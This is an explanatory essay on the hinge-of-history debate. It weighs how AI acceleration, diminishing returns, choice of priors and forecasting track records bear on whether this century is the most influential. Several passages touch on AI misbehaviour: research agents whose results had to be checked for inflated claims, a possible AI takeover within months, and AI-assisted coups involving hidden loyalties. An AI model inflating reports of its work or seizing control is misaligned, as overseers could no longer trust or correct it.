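The number of revolutions that AI brings forward depends on how fast technology moves and also on how long it keeps up that speed. Suppose that transformative AI arrives in 2040, and that at the old pace the four later revolutions would follow 100, 200, 300 and 400 years afterwards. Sixty years of this century would remain:

| Pace of technology from 2040 to 2100 | Years of progress at the old pace | Later revolutions before 2100 | Chance that this century has the most important |
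|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 | None | 20% |
| 3 times as fast | 180 | One | 40% |
| 6 times as fast | 360 | Three | 80% |
| 10 times as fast | 600 | All four | 100% |

A century's worth of progress in one decade would not be enough by itself. If technology moved ten times as fast in the 2040s and then returned to its old pace, the rest of this century would contain 100 years of progress from that decade and 50 from the next five. Only one of the later revolutions would arrive in time, and the chance that this century is the most influential would be 40%. A long period of moderate acceleration can therefore raise that chance more than a short burst of very fast progress. The 100% in the last row also depends on the assumption that there will be exactly four more revolutions.

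The acceleration might not last. In the same discussion, a critic of Karnofsky's growth forecasts pointed out that each researcher now makes fewer new discoveries than before, and that progress in computer hardware has been slowing. Even a world of digital people might then fail to produce explosive growth, because people may already have made most of the important discoveries. Karnofsky replied that the growth models he relied on already assume that ideas become harder to find. His reply addresses the general point about discoveries, but not how hard particular technologies are to build, which Denain and Ho want forecasters to study.

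The first commenter was not fully persuaded. They could imagine humans giving way to something else this century and still leaving a huge amount of progress for later centuries. They also considered value lock-in less likely than Karnofsky did, which matters because the objection applies only to futures without lock-in. If one set of values gains permanent control around 2050, later technological revolutions can't change that, however large they are.

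The commenter thought the number of later revolutions should have little effect on what people do now, since AI would be enormously important either way. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing a career, but a similar revolution in 2200 would give an altruist with a fund a reason to save some of the money.

### What one more unit can do

Even if AI brings most future revolutions into this century, the century might not rank first in influence per unit of resources. As MacAskill describes the time of perils view, altruists are unusually well placed to reduce extinction risk now, "perhaps because extinction risk reduction is unusually neglected". But AI will become less neglected as its importance becomes more obvious.

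A simple formula in the spirit of Trammell's model shows what this does to the comparison:

good done by one more unit = quality of opportunities / (total spending)^*k*

Here *k* measures how quickly further spending loses its effect. If *k* is 1, doubling the total halves what the next unit achieves. Suppose that opportunities to influence the long-run future are 100 times as good today as in 1960, but that people spend 1,000 times as much on them. With *k* = 1, one more unit does a tenth as much good now as it would have done then:

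100 / 1,000 = 0.1

With *k* = 0.5, it does about three times as much:

100 / √1,000 = 3.2

Shulman's suggestion that 1960 was a better time to work directly on long-run risks could therefore be right even if far more depends on what people do today. The commenter who asked about later revolutions similarly suggested that the best opportunities to influence AI may have come during the world wars or the Cold War. Whether these suggestions are right depends on how quickly returns diminish, and the evidence about AI's speed has no bearing on that.

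According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. Most spending of this kind makes AI more capable, so unlike another safety grant, it doesn't use up opportunities to make AI safer. It may create new ones if each new system brings risks that nobody has studied. But it can also make safety work more expensive, because AI companies compete with safety projects for researchers and chips.

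Some areas of AI safety are also less crowded than others. *Here Are The Pathways* describes AI-assisted coups as a highly neglected danger, because researchers have only recently explained convincingly how one might happen and have done little empirical work on it. One proposal is to audit AI systems for hidden loyalties. Someone who starts work on this now may have the advantages that Shulman attributes to the first people in any field, even though AI safety as a whole is no longer new. Some useful work was also impossible in 1960, or even in 2015, such as spending 11 weeks measuring how much AI was speeding up research at an AI company.

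AI could increase how much research a given amount of money buys. If a safety researcher can direct dozens of capable AI agents, a grant that once paid for one person's work might pay for the work of a team. Owen and Bye found that people had to check the agents' results for inflated claims, so this gain is currently smaller than it looks. Others can also use the same agents to make AI more capable, so the extra research does not necessarily favour safety.

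MacAskill used the example of Betamax to argue that very rapid change makes plans harder to carry out. If technology moved ten times as fast, a law that took five years to draft and pass would come into force after 50 years' worth of technical change, as if legislators had written today's internet rules in the 1970s. This delay would seriously hinder anyone trying to influence the transition through slow institutions, and more so in a faster takeoff.

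If a fast AI transition ends in lock-in, meaning that its results become permanent, a plan to affect the long-term future has to work for only a few years. A 17th-century campaigner who wanted to affect the present needed their ideas to survive for 400 years. Someone who helps decide in 2030 what values an AI system will have might need the decision to last only until 2040, if lock-in happens then. Fast change helps them if they can tell which decisions will last, but otherwise it leaves them little time to discover and correct a mistake.

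A very fast takeoff would also limit which resources are useful. If Christiano is right that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, there would not be enough time to train a new researcher or establish a new institute. The people with influence would be those who already run, work at or regulate AI companies, and extra money given to anyone else might achieve very little.

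## How far these probabilities can be trusted

MacAskill said in 2019 that his range of 0.1–1% felt made up. Karnofsky's 15–30% depends on two inputs that he didn't base on a model or a record of past cases. There are good reasons to distrust both estimates, though some are weaker than they look.

### The choice of prior

The same evidence can make the hinge hypothesis very unlikely or very likely, depending on the prior. This table applies three Bayes factors to MacAskill's prior for a century, Karnofsky's base rate for the launch of a galactic civilisation, and Ord's prior for a decisive event:

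| Starting probability | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 | Factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (Karnofsky) | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% (Ord) | 34% | 84% | 98% |

MacAskill thought the evidence could multiply the odds by 100 at most. That would raise his own prior to 0.1% and Ord's to 84%. Part of this gap comes from the wording, because a decisive event could happen this century without making it the most influential century.

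Appealing to ignorance does not settle which prior to use, and Ord described choosing one as "a bit of an art". MacAskill did not know which century would rank first, so he gave each the same chance, while Ord did not know how often decisive events happen and used a prior that falls over time. A later commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* imagined waking up with no knowledge of the world. The commenter argued that if the most important time is still to come, the chance that it falls in the next ten days should be the same whether you wake tomorrow or in a century. Only an exponential decline has this property, but ignorance gives no basis for choosing how steep the decline should be. If the chance that the most important time is still ahead halves every thousand years, this century gets 6.7%. If it halves every million years, this century gets 0.007%.

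Small changes to the claim matter too. In *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, Snodin suggests a "softer" version of value lock-in, which ends after a moderate time by cosmic standards, and thinks many people might find it more plausible than permanent lock-in. This version doesn't imply that we are among the most influential people ever, so someone could accept nearly everything Bostrom and Yudkowsky say about AI and still reject the hinge hypothesis.

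Writing the numbers down has at least shown people where they disagree. MacAskill told Ord he would have guessed that they differed mainly over the arguments for the time of perils and lock-in, and was surprised that the prior mattered more. An unstable estimate can be useful in this way even if it isn't a good guide to how much to spend.

### A forecast nobody can grade

Finding out whether this is the most influential century would require comparing it with every later one. John Adams, the second US president, wrote that the institutions then being made in America would not wholly wear out for thousands of years. More than two centuries later, it is still too early to tell whether he was right.

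Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, identify the same difficulty in forecasts of human extinction. Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and it is hard to find short-term questions whose answers help much in predicting the long run. They conclude that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to the subject.

Even a perfect answer might not help much. Suppose one forecaster gives the hinge hypothesis a 1% chance, another gives it 30%, and an infallible judge rules that it is false. The first forecaster expected that ruling with 99% confidence and the second with 70%:

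0.99 / 0.70 = 1.4

If the judge rules that the hypothesis is false, the ruling favours the first forecaster by a Bayes factor of only 1.4. A ruling that it is true would favour the second by a factor of 30, but both forecasters consider that less likely. Showing that someone's 1% should have been 10% normally takes dozens of similar forecasts, and there is only one history to test these forecasts against.

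People can still check some of the steps in these estimates. In 2060, it will be fairly clear whether transformative AI has arrived, and a forecaster who was badly wrong about it would deserve less trust on the other steps.

### Errors that move together

Errors in guesses that are multiplied together can cancel out, but only if the guesses go wrong for different reasons. Karnofsky's three inputs all depend on how powerful AI will be, so if he overrates it, all three are probably too high. Lowering each by a quarter reduces his estimate for the whole galaxy from 17% to 7%, and raising each by a quarter increases it to 33%.

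A shared cause can also make the product too low. Suppose you give equal weight to two views of AI. The probabilities of Karnofsky's three steps are 90%, 80% and 80% on the first view, and 44%, 20% and 20% on the second. The averages are 67%, 50% and 50%, very close to his own inputs, and they multiply to 17%. But the chance of all three steps happening is 58% on the first view and 2% on the second, which averages to 30%. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because it treats the steps as independent. If transformative AI arrives, that is a reason to favour the first view, so the later steps should then get probabilities above 50%. Karnofsky states his later inputs as conditional on the earlier steps, which is the right method, but a reader cannot tell whether he made this adjustment.

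Thorstad points out, in criticizing the time of perils view, that a high extinction risk makes a long future less likely, even though it also seems to make the present more important. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two such centuries and a 1% chance of surviving twenty. MacAskill's 2022 version of the hypothesis requires a vast future population, so people who raise their estimate of present danger should raise their probability for that version only if they have a separate reason to expect the danger to end soon.

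### Estimators who know one another

The published figures are not independent. In his chapter, MacAskill thanks the people who most influenced his thinking, including Ord, Trammell and Beckstead, and singles out Karnofsky and Shulman. Karnofsky's AI forecast relied on reports by Cotra and Davidson, who both worked at the organisation he had co-founded. Davidson later wrote about intelligence explosions with MacAskill. Agreement among these people about the probabilities is therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

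Some of them also have a professional stake in the answer. MacAskill helped found a research organisation to prepare for very advanced AI, and Karnofsky's grant-maker was funding work on AI risk when he wrote his series. People whose work would matter much less if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology may be slow to notice evidence that it is. Even without such incentives, there is a selection effect, because people who think the long-run future is impossible to predict rarely spend years estimating who will influence it.

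These pressures do not fully explain the estimates. When MacAskill published his low estimate, many longtermists he knew would, by his own account, have said more than 30%. He was arguing against his friends and against the urgency of much of the work they funded. Estimates within the community also differed by a factor of a hundred or more, which would be strange if its members were simply repeating one another. But these people mostly accepted longtermism, thought in Bayesian terms and had read the same books, so outsiders might have questioned assumptions that the whole community shared.

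### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Forecasts with known results are a better test than guesses about motives. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

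AI had improved much faster than most participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to the actual results on four tests:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
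| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four tests. If the tests were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give a factor of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved so quickly. A single typical row gives a factor of about 3, so the right figure is somewhere between 3 and 65. In the earlier example, a person needed a factor of 13.5 to raise their trust in Karnofsky's reasoning from 10% to 60%. These results might provide that much evidence about who understands AI progress, but they provide far less about who understands lock-in.

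The experts expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

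Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like being at the 3rd percentile instead of the 50th. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

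The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. They divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't support dismissing high estimates of AI risk because good forecasters reject them, or using recent AI progress to vindicate those estimates. Accuracy was measured on 38 questions, few of them about AI, which might be too few to detect a modest relationship. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

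### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

More recent forecasts were also too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares what various groups expected with what AI did over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a reader would have done fairly well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

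He also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and scored 94% in September 2026. He had not expected a score close to that until 2030. On a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. For three of his other forecasts, the results stayed within the ranges he had given, though one of the three, for AI companies' revenue, may prove too high.

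The largest error Todd reports is in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. Years of technical work on AI had not given the typical researcher a good sense of how fast it would improve.

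But most forecasters were right about the wider economy. Todd and most of the others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none, even though AI systems can solve problems that few mathematicians could. Karnofsky's argument depends on what AI does to the world, so these correct forecasts matter to it at least as much as the errors about mathematics.

### Which predictions one counts

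MacAskill's belief that inside-view reasoners have made better predictions fits some of this evidence, since the people who took AI's fast trends seriously beat the superforecasters on AI. But he mentions solar power as a success, and in a neighbouring field the tournament's forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture failed. A tally that included all three technologies would look much less impressive.

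MacAskill also chose whose predictions to count. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave most of the credit to "a certain number of people within this kind of community", and he mentioned only four successes. If 100 people each made four yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about six of them would get all four right. The people he credited used inside-view reasoning rather than chance, and some of them made money by betting on their views. But to show how much of their success was skill, he would have to choose the people before the results came in and then count all their predictions. He had himself mentioned a likely failure in 2019. In the late 1980s the Foresight Institute, a group of idealistic futurists, concentrated on nanotechnology, which turned out to matter less than AI.

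It can also be hard to tell whether a forecast takes the inside or the outside view. MacAskill counts people who extended the exponential growth in COVID-19 infections as inside-view reasoners, because they understood what was driving it. The tournament's rule for extending trends involved no understanding of their causes, yet no group of individual forecasters beat it. If extending a trend counts as the inside view when it works and the outside view otherwise, the inside view will always have a good record.

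A different selection of forecasts gives nearly the opposite result from Todd's. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had graded five of its 12 predictions, and only the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

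Both lists could be accurate. Todd mostly looks at the typical forecast in a group, while the Ledger covers forecasts that became famous because they were extreme. It also counts a prediction as a miss if it comes true a month late. *AI 2027*, an inside-view scenario, falls between them. Todd reports that AI has moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, so the scenario was too fast but more accurate than most. Lifland and Kokotajlo had put the 2025 figure at 58–66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, and at 75% or 84% when they averaged over individual predictions.

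Todd's evidence weakens the suspicion that people who expected transformative AI soon were mainly following fashion or their own hopes. If they had been, they should usually have expected too much, but most expected too little. These forecasts, however, covered periods of a few years and had clear answers. Forecasting a test score in 2026 requires knowing how AI responds to more computing power and better training. Judging whether this century will be more influential than all later ones also requires knowing whether institutions can last for millions of years, what technologies remain to be invented, and how much someone in the year 5000 will be able to change, and no forecaster has a record on any of these questions.

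### False alarms

People in earlier centuries also thought they lived at a decisive time. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus wrote that recent discoveries, the spread of printing and new political ideas had led "many able men" to expect changes "decisive of the future fate of mankind". The passage appears on *hinge of history*, a page of quotations. Almost two hundred years earlier, the Italian astrologer Tommaso Campanella had a character in a utopian tract claim that the past century had contained more history than the previous 4,000 years. Campanella wrote the tract in prison after plotting a revolution to bring about a new age, which he still believed was near when he died.

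It is hard to say which of these alarms were false, because some were partly right. The able men of 1798 lived at the start of the industrial revolution, and they were right to expect enormous changes. MacAskill includes that period among the times when people would have had misleading evidence, but if industry turns out to have put humanity on its path to AI, the evidence was only partly misleading. Campanella's character wrongly attributed printing, guns and the compass to Mercury, Mars and the Moon, but was right that these inventions mattered.

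Millenarian movements, which expect a sudden and total transformation of the world, are clearer failures. Another commenter on MacAskill's post noticed that Wikipedia's article on millenarianism lists belief in an AI intelligence explosion among many religious groups. The commenter thought the record of those groups counts heavily against the AI belief if people hold it for the same reasons, but much less if it comes from ordinary scholarship. The AI forecasters at least make predictions that can fail within a year or two, publish their errors, and move their dates both earlier and later. Scholarship is therefore a more plausible source for forecasts about AI itself than for predictions about its permanent effects, which nobody can test so soon.

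Alarms based on a specific mechanism have sometimes been right. A commenter pointed to Leo Szilard, the physicist who anticipated nuclear weapons and campaigned for democracies to build them before totalitarian states could. Szilard knew what would make such a weapon possible, so he had better grounds for alarm than someone who only sensed that the times were momentous. People who expect AI to automate research are more like Szilard when they forecast that automation than when they forecast society a million years later.

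### Missed changes

People have also failed to recognise real change. *Newton's System of the World and Comets* describes the elderly Isaac Newton telling his relative John Conduitt that humanity must be young. Newton reasoned that writing, long ships, printing and the needle had all appeared within recorded history, and that people would have invented them long before if they had existed for ever. He suspected that comets falling into the Sun could make it flare up and burn the Earth, and that God might then create new inhabitants. About eighteen centuries earlier, the Roman poet Lucretius had similarly concluded that the world was new, because shipbuilding, music and philosophy were still improving.

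Both men saw rapid progress and looked for an explanation that did not make their own time exceptional. In fact, humans had existed for a very long time and progress had only recently sped up, an explanation both men found absurd. Girolamo Cardano, who wrote his autobiography in 1575, noticed the same progress and seems to have accepted that he was lucky to be alive for it.

Newton's method would have worked for almost anyone else. Someone living at a random date in the past 50,000 years would probably have seen no progress and correctly concluded that humanity was old. The argument could mislead only people who lived between the beginning of modern science and the discovery of humanity's great age in the 19th century, a span of about 400 years, or 0.8% of the period. Newton's error shows that assuming one's own time is typical can lead an excellent thinker to invent a catastrophe to explain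 away what he sees, but not that the assumption is usually wrong.

Missed changes also affect MacAskill's Bayes factor. He assumed that people at the real hinge would be certain to see evidence of it. If they would see it only half the time, the factor falls from 100 to 50, so seeing such evidence is a weaker sign of living at the hinge. Seeing none is also weaker evidence against living at the hinge.

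### Whether people at a hinge could recognise it

Greg Lewis, another commenter on the 2019 post, concluded from MacAskill's argument that if the prior is tiny and the evidence is weak, even people who do live at the hinge should not believe it. On MacAskill's numbers, they would give it a probability of only 0.1%, even after seeing all the evidence that people at the hinge can be expected to see.

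A century can turn out to be the most influential even if people should not have expected it to be, just as someone can win a lottery they should not have expected to win. But this creates a problem for a plan to save money until the most influential century, because someone would have to know when it had arrived. Lewis doubted that people would ever be able to recognise it reliably. History might contain too little information, like a medical trial with too few patients.

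He proposed spending heavily whenever the evidence is unusually strong, even if it is not convincing. Suppose the prior for any decade is one in a million, and the evidence about this decade raises it to 1%. If nobody expects a probability that high again for a thousand years, altruists should perhaps stop their other work and focus on the present. They would probably be responding to a false alarm, but a fund that waits for certainty might never spend anything.

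MacAskill replied that he could imagine evidence that would make him highly confident of living at the hinge, so the chance of better evidence later was a reason to wait. He also found it hard to imagine giving this decade a 1% chance of being the hinge while being sure that each of the next 99 decades would get far less. He preferred that some people work on the present and others prepare for later. His expectations about AI have since changed in a way that makes Lewis's scenario easier to imagine. If the current surge in AI investment can happen only once, the coming decade could well look more promising than any of the 99 after it.

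### Whether the exact figure matters

In 2019, MacAskill thought it plausible that altruists should invest "significant resources" in work on present risks whether the probability of the hinge hypothesis was 0.1% or 30%. If so, much of the argument over the figure would matter little in practice. Whether he is right depends on what happens if the hypothesis is false.

Shulman suggested one way to think about this. If doubling the money spent at a given time always adds the same amount of good, a period with ten times as much influence should get ten times as much money, but not all of it. Suppose that a fund can spend in this period or in any of ten later ones. A unit of resources has an influence of 1 in an ordinary period and 1,000 at the hinge. The share to spend now is:

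expected influence now / (expected influence now + expected influence in all later periods)

Interest on savings does not change this share, because of the assumption about doubling. The shares are:

| Probability that the hinge is now | Share to spend now if there is no later hinge | Share to spend now if the hinge comes later whenever it is not now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 52% | 1.1% |
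| 10% | 91% | 10% |
| 30% | 97% | 30% |

The middle column supports MacAskill's remark, since even a 0.1% chance justifies spending a sixth of the fund now, because no later time is likely to be a much better one to spend. In the last column, the share spent now is almost the same as the probability, so raising the probability from 0.1% to 30% increases present spending about 150-fold. The real situation is probably between the two. The most influential time might already be over, a later hinge might come after the fund has disappeared, or, as Lewis feared, nobody might recognise it. Each possibility moves the answer towards the middle column and makes the exact probability less important.

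The results also depend on the invented figure of 1,000. If the hinge had only 100 times the influence of an ordinary period, a 0.1% chance of living at it would barely change the middle column. The fund would spend 10% now, compared with 9% if all periods were alike.

The effective altruism movement's spending in 2019 was low by most of these standards. Shulman estimated that the movement was spending perhaps 1–2% of its resources a year, or less if one counted the future donations and working lives of people who had not yet joined. So someone could have thought the hinge hypothesis fairly unlikely and still wanted the movement to spend faster.

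When estimates are this unstable, a range represents them better than a single figure, but a donor deciding how much to spend needs the average of the probabilities they take seriously, weighted by how much they trust each. Someone who trusts 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30% equally has an average of about 10%, nearly all of it from the two highest figures. Giving the 30% no weight lowers the average to 3.7%, while replacing the 0.1% with one in a million hardly changes it. The extremely low priors that have taken up so much of the debate therefore matter to this person only if they are a reason to stop trusting the higher estimates.
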